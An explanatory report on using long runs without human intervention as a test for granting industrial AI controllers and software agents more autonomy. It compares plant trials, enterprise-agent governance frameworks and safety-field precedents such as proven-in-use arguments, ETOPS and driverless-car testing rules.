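# Operating periods without human intervention as a test for granting autonomy to industrial AI

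## What is a zero-intervention threshold, and why is it used?

A zero-intervention threshold is a rule for deciding when people may stop supervising an industrial AI system. An organisation lets the system act on its own once it has run for a set period, such as six consecutive months, without human intervention. The rule can cover software that controls a chemical process or newer software agents that resolve maintenance tickets or place orders.

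One such decision involved a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which separates liquids by boiling point as part of butadiene production. *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, in Chemical Processing, reports that the plant's automatic controls could not manage two of the column's valves, so operators set them by hand. In January 2022 the plant's owner, JSR (the business is now ENEOS Materials), and the control-equipment maker Yokogawa put an AI controller in charge of those valves. It ran the column for 35 days, or 840 hours, while operators watched. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the product met its specification and that "basically, no human intervention was required". "Basically" allows for some human involvement, and the company published no count of interventions.

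The trial resumed after a planned maintenance shutdown. In March 2023, after almost a year of testing, the companies announced that the plant would formally adopt the controller (Yokogawa, 2023). Neither announcement states a criterion that the trial had to meet. Adoption also didn't settle whether operators could stop watching the controller. In December 2025, a Yokogawa consultant told Chemical Processing that the controller was still running, and also said that plants still need a human in the loop. A plant that wants to relieve operators of watching the controller needs a test, and a long run without intervention is the obvious candidate.

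### The parts of the rule

For the column, a threshold might allow the current version of the controller to set the two valves during normal running, with no operator assigned to watch them, once it has set them for six consecutive months without an intervention. Any intervention would restart the count. This rule specifies the system, the scope, the period, what counts as an intervention, what restarts the count, and what the controller is then permitted to do. A plant can change what the rule means by changing any of these.

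The hardest part is defining intervention. The word ordinarily means a human action that overrides, corrects, stops or replaces the AI system's action during operation. An operator who switches a valve to manual has clearly intervened, but one who phones the upstream unit to ask for a steadier feed arguably has not, even though the request helped the controller. Interlocks, which automatically block or stop equipment when conditions are unsafe, are not human, so on a literal reading a column could trip on its interlocks three times and still have a clean run, meaning a continuous period with no recorded intervention.

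Some organisations count only serious interventions. *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC, requires "zero critical override events", so corrections of minor errors do not count. In its example, staff modified 15 of the 1,240 invoice exceptions that a system processed in 90 days, and all 15 were of low value. The system meets IDC's override condition but would fail a strict zero-intervention rule.

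The reset clause also needs careful wording. The plant in Yokkaichi had to stop the column for maintenance whatever the controller did, and a rule requiring unbroken calendar time would have discarded the first 35 days. The plant could instead pause the clock for planned stops and restart it from zero only for faults in the AI system. It would also need to decide whether new software restarts the clock.

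The permission can be narrow and temporary. IDC wants it to cover only the precise activity that the system has demonstrated. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a governance scheme for AI agents, adds automatic demotion after any significant incident. Without a clause like this, a system that passed once keeps its autonomy however it behaves later.

### Which step up the rule governs

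Engineers usually describe industrial autonomy in levels, loosely modelled on those for self-driving cars. ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm, publishes a scale that much of the process industry uses.

| Level | What the automation does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing automatic | Make every decision and perform every function |
| 1, operations assistance | Supplies data for decisions | Run the operation |
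| 2, regulatory automation | Holds a variable such as flow at a set value | Choose the values and handle everything else |
| 3, advanced regulatory | Recognises most abnormal conditions and reacts to them | Stay available for abnormalities that nobody programmed for |
| 4, select autonomy | Takes certain decisions alone, such as switching to a standby pump, and notifies people | Repair the cause and return the system to autonomous operation |
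| 5, full autonomy | Runs the whole operation | Possibly nothing on site |

A zero-intervention threshold fits the step from level 3 to level 4 best. At level 3, someone has to be on hand for the unexpected. Wiese compares the levels with those for driving in *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, where level 4 means that the human need not pay attention in the circumstances the system covers. In *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer refine ARC's upper levels for two associations of automation users, WIB and NAMUR. They define level 4 partly by duration, with selected process units running autonomously from one planned shutdown to the next. This period has no fixed number of months, since plants schedule shutdowns differently.

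The levels are coarse, and units in the same plant can be at different levels. Self-assessments also vary. ACHEMA, the process-industry trade fair, reports that most participants in a survey at NAMUR's November 2025 conference put themselves at level 2. Schneider Electric, which sells automation equipment, asked 400 energy and chemicals executives to rate their companies on ARC's scale and got an average of 3.52. Executives may rate their plants more generously than automation engineers do. Anyone who claims that a plant "is at level 4" needs to state which unit and which decisions they mean.

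Passing a zero-intervention threshold changes how much an AI system is permitted to do without human supervision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a less capable one may have a lot if its task is simple and well scoped. Passing would not change the column controller's software. The clean run is evidence about whether to trust that software with less supervision.

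### Process controllers and language-model agents

The column controller only reads sensors and sets valves. Yokogawa trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) on a simulator built from the plant's design information, then checked it against past operating data and live data before connecting it. Yokogawa says the same control model stayed in use after the plant made modifications during the shutdown. An operating record covers a single controller only if nobody retrains it during that period. If engineers retrain it every month, a six-month record covers six different controllers, and the plant needs a reason to think that results from the earlier ones help show how the latest will perform.

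An agent built on a language model is harder to define. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) describe systems in which surrounding software routes a model's inputs and outputs so that the model can plan, use tools and act over many steps. They examined AutoGen, an open-source framework for building such agents. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent seeks human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. A threshold rule for an agent would be a condition for changing that setting. Developers often do not wait to meet such a condition, and seven of the ten AutoGen applications that Cihon and colleagues scored were already at the most autonomous grade for human involvement.

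Cloud Security Alliance stresses that agents give probabilistic responses that vary with context, while older security frameworks assume systems follow deterministic rules. The contrast with conventional control is real but easy to overstate. Wiese grants that a single control loop is deterministic but questions whether a plant with hundreds or thousands of interacting loops is. Task variety is probably the more important difference for a threshold rule. A controller does one job for thousands of hours, while an agent may do a thousand different tasks, some of them only once. A run of the same length without intervention is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is reliable, unless its work is very repetitive.

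### Why organisations use the rule

The strongest reason to use a zero-intervention threshold is that the evidence comes from the site itself. IDC argues that an organisation should not grant autonomy on the basis of vendor benchmarks, demonstrations or other customers' aggregate data, because trust depends on performance in its own environment. For example, rain and snow disturb the column by changing the air temperature suddenly, and over the year the controller had to handle a swing of about 40°C. A simulator can include only the weather and plant behaviour that its builders thought to model.

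The evidence is also cheap. The plant has to run anyway, the control system already records its data, and the operator who would intervene is already in the room. JSR shipped what the column made during the trial. A dedicated test campaign would cost money and perhaps lost production, whereas a supervised run mostly costs patience. (It does keep an operator tied up for the whole period, which matters in an industry that is short of experienced ones.)

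Another reason to use the threshold is that a manager who could not assess a reinforcement-learning algorithm can understand "six months, no interventions". IDC recommends a time-stamped record that procurement, compliance and audit staff can review independently. It also reports that regulators, auditors and cyberinsurers have begun to ask whether firms show due care by deploying available automation. This pressures firms to automate, and a clean record can help a firm show that it did so carefully. IDC gives no cases or figures for this, and it writes about business functions such as vendor-risk scoring and invoicing, so its relevance to a chemical plant's insurer is a guess.

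The rule also resembles how people earn responsibility. Cloud Security Alliance deliberately names its four levels Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal, and compares promotion between them to an employee's. The analogy makes the rule easy to accept, but it assumes that an uneventful period justifies the same expectations of a controller as of a person. A supervisor who watches a trainee operator for six uneventful months also learns how the trainee thinks, and can reasonably expect some common sense in an emergency that never came up. The same period with a controller gives much weaker grounds for that expectation. Cloud Security Alliance itself lists predictable human behaviour among the assumptions that agents break, which fits poorly with promoting them as if they were employees.

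### Three claims that a clean run may have to support

People use the same run without human intervention to argue that a system is productive, needs little help, and is safe, but each claim requires different evidence.

Productivity is the easiest to establish, because every hour of operation yields a measurement. The companies in Yokkaichi reported using 40% less steam than under manual control and making no off-specification product. These are the companies' own figures, but a year of meter readings is a lot of data, and a few interventions would hardly have affected the results.

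An intervention count most directly tests the claim that a system needs little help, but even for that claim it is an approximation. Plant managers want to know how often intervention was needed to prevent a failure, and the count can differ from this because operators sometimes step in unnecessarily and sometimes fail to step in when they should.

Safety is much harder to demonstrate with such a test, because dangerous events ought to be very rare. During the 35-day test, the plant kept its existing interlocks and emergency shutdown, and had planned responses to an AI malfunction. Yokogawa wrote that the test "confirmed that reinforcement learning AI can be safely applied in an actual plant", but it supports only the claim that the controller and those safeguards together got through 840 hours. It provides little evidence of how often the controller alone would create a dangerous condition.

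Some basic reliability theory makes the difficulty precise. Exposure is the amount of operation observed, which one can count in hours, batches, decisions or demands. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. The simplest way to connect them is the Poisson model, which assumes that failures arrive independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the failure rate is $\lambda$ and the exposure is $t$, then

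$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The product $\lambda t$ is the expected number of failures over the run. Suppose a controller, left alone, would fail once every 840 hours on average. Over a 35-day trial, the expected number of failures is 1, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. A controller ten times more reliable would finish without a failure about 90% of the time. The trial therefore favours the better controller, but more than a third of controllers as unreliable as the first would also pass. The assumptions that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate are also shaky in a real plant, because a storm can cause several upsets in one night and a software update can change the rate.

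Safety engineers work with far lower rates. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Even SIL 1, the least demanding, requires a function in continuous use to average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (more than eleven years). Process plants meet such targets with separate protective systems under a related standard, IEC 61511. ACHEMA expects these systems to stay separate in autonomous plants, with the AI optimising within limits it cannot override.

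### Where six months comes from

No standard or regulation appears to prescribe six consecutive months without intervention for industrial AI. IDC leaves the length of its measurement window open, Cloud Security Alliance asks for eight weeks before its highest level, and the column in Yokkaichi ran for almost a year before formal adoption. Six months of continuous running is roughly 4,400 hours of exposure. The six-month period may have been chosen only because it is easy to remember and fits a budget cycle.

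## What periods are set for industrial AI today?

Published rules for software agents require between two and eight weeks at each level of autonomy. Plants that let AI control their equipment have tested it for between two days and almost a year. None of these periods is six months. They measure different things, so a longer period is not necessarily a stricter test.

### Rules for software agents

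The most detailed timetable is in the Agentic Trust Framework, which the Cloud Security Alliance published on its site in February 2026. The framework's author, Josh Woodruff, is a research fellow at the alliance and runs MassiveScale.AI, which offers training and help with implementing the framework. The alliance announced in April that it had acquired the framework, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026). In June the alliance released *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a paper for open peer review that adopts the framework's four levels.

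Woodruff wrote the framework for enterprise agents, such as those that reorder stock or resolve IT tickets. An agent starts as an Intern, which can read data and write reports but change nothing. After at least two weeks it can become a Junior, which recommends actions that a person must approve one by one. After at least four more weeks, if people have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations, it can become a Senior, which carries out permitted types of action and notifies people afterwards. After at least eight more weeks without a critical incident, it can become a Principal, which works alone within its domain and refers only unusual cases to people. An agent therefore needs at least 14 weeks to become a Principal, and on the fastest route it acts without prior approval only in the last eight.

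The minimum times belong to a performance gate, which also covers accuracy and availability. Four other gates set no period of their own:

- The agent must pass security checks, which for a Principal include penetration testing and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave).
- It must show measurable business value.
- It must have had no critical incidents at its current level. This applies to every promotion, not only the last.
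- Named people must sign off, including a risk committee for a Principal.

The eight-week condition counts critical incidents rather than interventions, so it is much weaker than a zero-intervention rule. Suppose a Senior agent resolves 200 IT tickets every working day, or 8,000 over eight weeks. Promotion to Principal requires accuracy above 99%, so the agent could get up to 79 tickets wrong. Even if staff reversed every one of those errors, the agent would still pass if none caused a critical incident. Woodruff's post doesn't define "critical". It also sets no minimum number of actions, so an agent that handled only 50 tickets in eight weeks could qualify.

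Woodruff gives no reason for choosing two, four and eight weeks. His estimates for building the supporting security controls also start at two, four and eight weeks, so the periods may be partly based on the implementation schedule. In his one practical example, an unnamed healthcare IT team kept an agent at Intern level for two weeks and then measured its recommendations for four, approving over 95% of them unchanged. The example ends before the agent acts on its own and doesn't test the eight-week period.

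IDC takes a different approach. Its conditions come from Philip D. Harris, a research director who covers governance, risk and compliance software, and they are a consultancy's advice to buyers and vendors. Harris requires all six at once before a system may act autonomously:

1. The system has stayed above the accuracy thresholds for every metric that applies to the activity.
2. It has handled a statistically significant volume of real transactions.
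3. No one has had to correct an error of high or critical severity during the measurement window.
4. The audit trail is complete for all the activity measured.
5. Every output includes a rationale and an indication of confidence that a reviewer can evaluate.
6. The proposed autonomy covers only the activity that the system has demonstrated.

Harris sets no universal period but suggests, as examples, 60 days for a trial of IT incident classification, 90 for screening job applicants and 30 for reconciling accounts at a financial close. The 30-day period looks short, because a company that closes its books monthly would probably complete only one close in that time. The six conditions also allow an organisation to start its measurement window just after the last critical override.

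The volume condition addresses a gap in Woodruff's framework, but Harris leaves it vague. Statistical significance applies to a result tested against a hypothesis, such as "the error rate is 2% or higher", not to a number of transactions, and Harris names no hypothesis or confidence level. He also gives 98% agreement between the AI system and human reviewers as a signal for reducing oversight of vendor-risk scoring, without deriving that figure.

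### Thresholds that depend on the cost of an error

Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026), in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity*, propose thresholds for autonomy that don't include a time period. Two work for the mining company Eramet and the third is a professor at Mines Paris. Their system uses a language model to answer questions from dispatchers at an open-pit mine, passing parts of each question to specialised agents. They argue that an error is more serious when the resulting action is hard to undo, so an agent should meet stricter requirements as it gains autonomy.

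Two requirements are the same at every level. In scenarios critical to health, safety or the environment, the agent must make no tool calls (instructions to other software) that would cause harm. It must also log every decision completely. Guerin and colleagues derive the first requirement from the fail-safe principle of IEC 61508 and the second from ISO 31000, a risk-management standard.

The other requirements depend on the agent's mode. In suggestion mode, the dispatcher makes every decision, and the agent need only do better than a dispatcher working without it. In approval mode, the agent acts once a dispatcher has validated its recommendation. The paper requires success on 90% of tasks in this mode, weighted by how critical each task is, and a valid sequence of steps in 85%. In automatic mode, the agent acts alone, but only on bounded, reversible actions that people have authorised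 in advance. The paper says the thresholds should be tighter still in this mode, but gives no figures. A plant would want a zero-intervention threshold for automatic mode.

Guerin and colleagues chose 85% because they think a dispatcher checking a less reliable agent would have to reconstruct its reasoning from scratch, so approval would save no time. They describe both figures as consistent with SIL 2, which allows a dangerous failure on between one in 1,000 and one in 100 demands.

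The connection to SIL 2 is loose. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks fails on one in ten, which is 10 to 100 times the rate that SIL 2 tolerates for dangerous failures. Most failed tasks would presumably not be dangerous, and a dispatcher would catch some of the rest, but then SIL 2 provides no basis for choosing 90% over 80% or 95%. Nor does IEC 61508 require a true rate of zero harmful calls, since it permits a small rate of dangerous failure. The zero requirement makes more sense as a scoring rule under which a single harmful call in the test scenarios fails the agent.

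The paper describes its 90% and 85% thresholds as working values, which a panel of dispatchers and superintendents should later adjust. The planned tests would put agents in a simulated operations centre, with scenarios such as severe weather, critical equipment failure and corrupted sensor feeds. The test harness has not yet been built, and the system does not yet enforce its independent safety-rule checks while running, so no agent has passed these thresholds.

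Their prototype does show that a trial lasting many weeks can involve little use. Dispatchers tried it at an Eramet site from 7 April to 30 June 2026. Those twelve weeks are longer than the eight that Woodruff requires before an agent becomes a Principal, but the dispatchers used the prototype on only 31 days. The paper's cost figures imply only 40 to 70 queries in total, fewer than the number of cases the busy ticket agent in the earlier example would handle in one day.

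### What the plants did

To pass its first run, the distillation column in Yokkaichi had to operate wholly under the AI's control for at least 30 days before a scheduled shutdown. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, reports this requirement in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. ENEOS Materials also wanted the column to produce on-specification product stably, using mainly recovered waste heat. The run lasted 35 days and ended when the plant stopped for annual maintenance. Hasegawa gives no statistical reason for 30 days, and the maintenance schedule limited how long the run could last.

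Those 35 days came at the end of an 18-month project. The AI needed about 30 trials on the simulator, and later checks on live data included asking veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story with interviews of plant staff, describes a further step in which operators entered the AI's valve settings into the control system by hand. This resembles Woodruff's Junior level, since a person had to carry out each recommendation. Yokogawa doesn't report how long this stage lasted, although the plant could have learned as much about the controller from it as from the autonomous run.

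The interviews also complicate the claim that the AI needed no help. During the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of and this made them nervous. Hasegawa writes that the run required no manual intervention, and the customer story doesn't mention anyone stopping the AI. But the calls suggest that operators were reluctant to step in without someone else's agreement. If they had felt free to switch the AI off themselves, it might not have run for 35 days without intervention.

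Neither Yokogawa nor ENEOS Materials says that it tested the controller for almost a year before adopting it in order to cover the seasons. That would have been a good reason, because the first run took place entirely in winter, but the companies' 2023 announcement presents year-round stability as a finding.

It is also unclear whether a single version of the controller completed the whole test. According to the 2023 announcement, the same control model could remain in use after a shutdown. This seems to conflict with the customer story, which reports that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after Yokogawa revised the model using the plant's data on its behaviour. The announcement may refer to another shutdown, or use "same" loosely. If the customer story is right, the 35-day run and the year that followed used two different versions. Plant staff were working on yet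 another version when Yokogawa interviewed them, and planned to return to the current one if the new one didn't work.

ENEOS Corporation, whose group includes ENEOS Materials, started with a much shorter run at its Kawasaki refinery. It worked with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, on a system that predicts sensor readings and adjusts valves in a butadiene extraction unit. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) reports two consecutive days of autonomous operation. After repeated tests, the system has operated continuously since January 2023, according to ENEOS (2023).

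About 13 months passed between the announcement of the two-day trial and continuous operation. Neither company reports how much of that time the AI spent in control, what results they required from the tests, or how often operators intervened. The AI's job may also have changed, since it adjusted 12 valves in the two-day trial but nine in the later tests, and the announcements don't explain the difference. The 2023 announcement claims better economy and efficiency than manual operation, but this is evidence about productivity more than about the need for supervision.

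A year later the companies extended the approach to Kawasaki's atmospheric distillation unit, which separates crude oil. Indian Chemical News (2024) reports that continuous autonomous operation began there in January 2024, with the AI monitoring 24 key factors and adjusting 13 valves. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that the crude unit has as many as 930 sensors to monitor and that the AI is in regular operation on both units. A year on the butadiene unit presumably gave the companies some confidence, but the two units do different jobs. ENEOS (2024) released a stability chart with its news about the crude unit, but the same chart had already appeared in the butadiene announcement, so it adds no separate evidence.

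At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Aramco gave several AI agents control of acid gas removal, which uses an amine solution to strip unwanted gases from natural gas. The agents use the same learning algorithm as the controller in Yokkaichi. Yokogawa (2025) reports that it first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated their reliability. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, which closely follows the vendor's account, adds that engineers tested the agents in the simulator against a wide range of disturbances and checked how they behaved near operating limits.

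Yokogawa then introduced the agents to one part of the unit after another, in three phases, until they controlled its core process. It connected them to the plant's existing control system and left the safety functions and interlocks in place. A fault in one subsection during an early phase would probably have done less damage than a fault across the whole unit. Yokogawa doesn't report how long each phase lasted or what the agents had to achieve before the next one began.

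The early results include 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity and a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". A decrease means operators were still intervening, so Fadhili would fail a strict zero-intervention rule. Yet the agents were already controlling the process directly when Yokogawa announced the results in October 2025, while the detailed evaluation was still under way.

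### How the periods compare

In all three industrial deployments, the companies were deciding whether to let an AI controller operate the process. None of them reports a rule under which operators could stop watching the controller after a set time without intervention. Woodruff and Harris link a clean record to less supervision, but for work such as IT tickets and invoices. Proposing six months for a chemical plant therefore combines a type of rule designed for office software with a test length closer to those that plants have used.

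The plant results also come from companies that built, sold or bought the systems. These companies have little reason to publicise a trial that went badly, so we can't tell from successful runs of 35 days or a year how many other controllers failed sooner.

| System | Period | What people counted | Autonomy granted | Protection that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise agent, Intern to Junior (Cloud Security Alliance) | At least 2 weeks | Critical incidents: zero | Recommends actions | A person approves every action |
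| Enterprise agent, Junior to Senior (Cloud Security Alliance) | At least 4 weeks | Accepted recommendations: over 95%; critical incidents: zero | Acts, then notifies people | Limits on actions and transactions |
| Enterprise agent, Senior to Principal (Cloud Security Alliance) | At least 8 weeks | Accuracy: over 99%; critical incidents: zero | Acts alone within its domain | Continuous monitoring; automatic demotion |
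| Business AI (IDC) | None fixed; example trials of 30 to 90 days | Critical overrides: zero; also accuracy and volume | Performs the demonstrated activity alone | Scheduled reviews; people can take back control |
| Mining agents, approval mode (Guerin and colleagues; proposed, untested) | None | Harmful calls in critical scenarios: zero; task success: 90%; valid steps: 85% | Acts after validation | Dispatcher's approval |
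| Yokkaichi column, first run (Chemical Processing; vendor-reported) | 35 days, against a pass mark of 30 | Days under AI control; product quality; use of waste heat | Further field testing | Interlocks; emergency shutdown; return to normal control |
| Yokkaichi column, whole test (Yokogawa; vendor-reported) | Almost a year | Stability; product quality; steam use | Formal adoption | Plant safety systems; return to normal control |
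| Kawasaki butadiene unit (ENEOS and Preferred Networks; company-reported) | 2 days, then repeated tests of unstated length | Stability; economy and efficiency | Continuous operation | Not stated |
| Fadhili gas plant (Yokogawa; vendor-reported) | Three phases of unstated length | Amine, steam and power use; manual interventions: fewer, not zero | Direct control of acid gas removal | Existing interlocks and safety functions |

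## What do older safety fields require?

Engineers in older safety fields have long treated operating history as evidence. Functional-safety standards are stricter than a zero-intervention threshold in that they require far more hours than one plant can supply in six months, all on an unchanged product. Aviation and road regulators are more lenient in that they accept some failures, but they want to know what caused them and don't rely on the operating record alone.

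### Proven in use

A proven-in-use argument holds that a component is fit for a safety role because of its recorded operating history. Engineers mostly need one to reuse an existing component. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives the examples of putting an off-the-shelf part into a safety system and using a product certified for a low safety integrity level (SIL) at a higher one. Schäbe works for TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, and Braband for Siemens.

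Standards differ in how much operating history they require. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) gives one year or longer as an example of the service record that IEC 61508 requires. It also cites numerical criteria, such as period of use, number of operations and failure rate, in part 7 of IEC 61508 and clause 14 of ISO 26262-8, part of the functional-safety standard for road vehicles.

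The railway standard EN 50129 goes much further for SIL 3 and SIL 4, the two most demanding grades. Schäbe and Braband report that it recommends 1 million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, a safety analysis, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. Their figures come from the 2003 edition, which doesn't explain them, so a supplier would have to check whether they still apply in the 2018 edition.

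One machine would need 114 years to run for a million hours, so a supplier has to pool records from many machines. A thousand machines could reach the total in six weeks, but that would still fall short of the two-year minimum. That minimum presumably exists because six weeks would show little about the effects of winter, wear or maintenance. A six-month threshold, like the Cloud Security Alliance's eight weeks, sets a minimum for calendar time but not for total operating hours.

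### The dispute over software

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 proposes a simple statistical model for estimating software reliability from operating experience. Schäbe and Braband wrote in 2015 that the annex was controversial and under revision, and they found considerable confusion about what "software reliability" means. A program normally does the same thing every time it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, so it isn't obvious how it could have a failure rate. Schäbe and Braband insist that only the physical system running the software can fail.

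Most recent approaches relied on elementary probability, such as urn models, which treat each use of the software as a draw from an urn containing a few bad balls. Schäbe and Braband object that such models impose very restrictive requirements on the software, and they offer a more general argument.

In this model, the randomness comes from the environment. The software's output at any moment depends on the whole sequence of inputs so far. Nearly all sequences lead to a correct output, but a few trigger a fault. If the inputs vary randomly, the software will occasionally receive one of those few, so its failures will look random to an outsider even though the program is deterministic.

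Suppose fault $i$ causes a failure once every $a_i$ hours on average. Over $t$ hours it then causes $t/a_i$ failures on average. If there are many faults, each shows itself rarely, and they act independently, a theorem by the mathematician Grigelionis implies that the total number of failures approximately follows the Poisson model, with the rate

$$\lambda = \sum_i \frac{1}{a_i}$$

Ten faults that each appear once in 100,000 hours would together cause a failure about once in 10,000 hours. An engineer can therefore use the Poisson formula for deterministic software. An engineer can also use it for a neural network that no longer learns, if conditions in the plant vary enough.

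The argument works only if the operating record is a good statistical sample. Schäbe and Braband derive these requirements:

- The environment must affect the component randomly and must be typical of its intended use. All the units in the record must work in similar environments.
- The units must themselves be similar. A bug fix usually turns a component into a different one.
- Operators must be able to observe every failure, and must record it.
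- They must also record how long each unit was in use, including when it was out of service.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how a safety record can mislead when conditions change. It gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only when an operator entered an unusual series of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. The risk from this fault probably grew as operators became more skilled, so the early record, with no incidents, would have understated it.

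Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had completed about 50,000 treatments before the first incident. They compare this with the 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure that IEC 61508 would require for SIL 1. The comparison counts each treatment as a full hour, which is generous for a machine that they assume treated 20 patients a day. With a more realistic treatment time, the record would fall even further short of the requirement.

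Their other example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused a navigation subsystem from Ariane 4 and tested it less because of its good record. Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally, which pushed a number in the old software out of range. Further successful flights of Ariane 4 wouldn't have exposed the problem, because that rocket flew a different path.

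For machine learning, the requirement that the product stay the same is the hardest to meet. Morikawa and Matsubara write that both the software binary and the processor chip must be identical throughout the record. They compare five ways of making a machine-learning component acceptable under functional-safety standards and roughly score each for cost and difficulty. The proven-in-use route ties for the best total score, but it gets the worst possible score for work after retraining because retraining isn't allowed. If a revised controller did take over in Yokkaichi after the 35-day run, those 35 days wouldn't count towards its record.

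### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

The closest precedent for granting more freedom after a set number of months comes from aviation. An airliner that loses one of its two engines has to reach an airport on the other. US rules require twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at single-engine speed, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a longer diversion. Flights beyond that limit are called extended operations, or ETOPS. The FAA began to allow diversions of up to 120 minutes in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988. The rule applies over land as well as oceans.

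The original ETOPS approvals required two separate records, according to FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). The world fleet with the same combination of airplane and engine had to accumulate 250,000 hours with an acceptable rate of engine failure, which is evidence about the engine. The airline also needed 12 consecutive months of experience with that combination, as evidence that its own mechanics, dispatchers and crews could operate the airplane properly.

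Applicants can still take this route. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Appendix K to Part 25* sets the requirements for the airplane, and *Appendix P to Part 121* sets those for the airline. The FAA's guidance supplements Appendix P.

| Longest diversion | Airline's experience | In-flight engine shutdowns allowed, per 1,000 engine-hours across the world fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 12 consecutive months with the airplane and engine (guidance) | 0.05, with fixes that would bring it down to 0.02 |
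| 180 minutes | 12 consecutive months of 120-minute ETOPS (guidance) | 0.02 |
| 240 minutes | An existing 180-minute approval and ETOPS experience that satisfies the FAA (regulation) | 0.01 |
| Over 240 minutes | 24 consecutive months at 180 minutes or more, including 12 at 240 (regulation) | 0.01 |

All of these steps allow some in-flight shutdowns. Under the limit for 120-minute diversions, a fleet that flew 250,000 engine-hours in a year could have 12 and still qualify. But the applicant must list every unplanned shutdown with its cause, as well as every occasion when an engine kept running but didn't deliver the thrust the crew wanted. For each event the applicant must show an effective fix, unless nobody can determine the cause, no fix is technically feasible, or the fleet's shutdown rate is already low enough.

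The applicant must also assess the airplane's other important systems. A flight test must then show that a crew can manage a diversion with one engine out and the worst failures of other systems that could occur in service. After approval, the airline must keep monitoring engine reliability and act if shutdowns become too frequent.

Other aviation rules also set 12-month minimums. CARC, Jordan's aviation regulator, normally requires at least 12 consecutive months before it authorises 180-minute diversions, according to its *ETOPS Approval Process*. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a separate part of the US rules for smaller commercial operators required ETOPS applicants to have at least 12 months' experience of international flying, which could include flights to Hawaii.

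The FAA can adjust its 12-month requirement. It may accept less time from an airline that has extensive experience with a related engine. It may ask for more if the airplane has not yet gone through heavy maintenance or has made unusually few takeoffs. People are likely to introduce faults during a major overhaul, so a year of flying without one does not test for those faults.

The FAA also lets applicants replace most or all of the service record with other evidence. A manufacturer can get a new airplane approved through the Early ETOPS method. It must show that it has corrected relevant problems from its earlier airplanes. It must also run a validation test on the propulsion system, take the system apart for inspection, and fly simulated ETOPS flights, including diversions of the maximum length. A combined method requires most of the Early ETOPS tests and 15,000 engine-hours of service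 instead of the usual 250,000.

Airlines can similarly qualify by proving their maintenance and operating procedures one by one. The FAA wrote in 2008 that most approvals since it introduced this accelerated option had used it. So even in the field with the clearest rule about consecutive months, most applicants eventually qualified without completing them.

Under the accelerated option, the airline should apply six months before it plans to start ETOPS, and reviews normally continue until at least six months after the start. This gives the FAA and the airline time to check procedures. Neither period has to be free of failures or human intervention.

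### Test miles for driverless cars

California grants cars more autonomy in stages, much as a plant would with an AI controller. A manufacturer first tests its cars with a driver who can take over, then tests them without one, and then applies to deploy them commercially. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the current rules on 28 April 2026. Manufacturers must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

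The California DMV's legal text, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, counts only miles driven in autonomous mode on public roads, and these must cover all the conditions in which the car is designed to work. The first requirement for low-speed vehicles is 10,000 miles. Makers of heavy trucks can drive up to 400,000 of the first 500,000 miles outside California, but must report that testing in the same detail.

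The rule sets a distance but no minimum time. Fifty cars that each covered 100 autonomous miles a day would finish the first phase in ten days. The miles don't have to be consecutive, so the count doesn't restart when a driver takes over. The manufacturer must identify the software version in each test car, but the mileage requirement has no condition that all the miles come from a single version, which makes it much looser on that point than proven in use.

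The text sets no maximum number of failures either. The manufacturer must report every system failure that affected the car's ability to drive in the previous year, along with everything that contributed to each failure. It must also submit its collision reports and data on braking events. The DMV can ask for more information before it decides.

Since the 2026 rules took effect, each application must also describe a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The description covers up to 14 topics, including validation, cybersecurity, remote assistance and the response to crashes. Before any road testing, the manufacturer must test the vehicles in controlled conditions that simulate the intended roads as closely as practicable.

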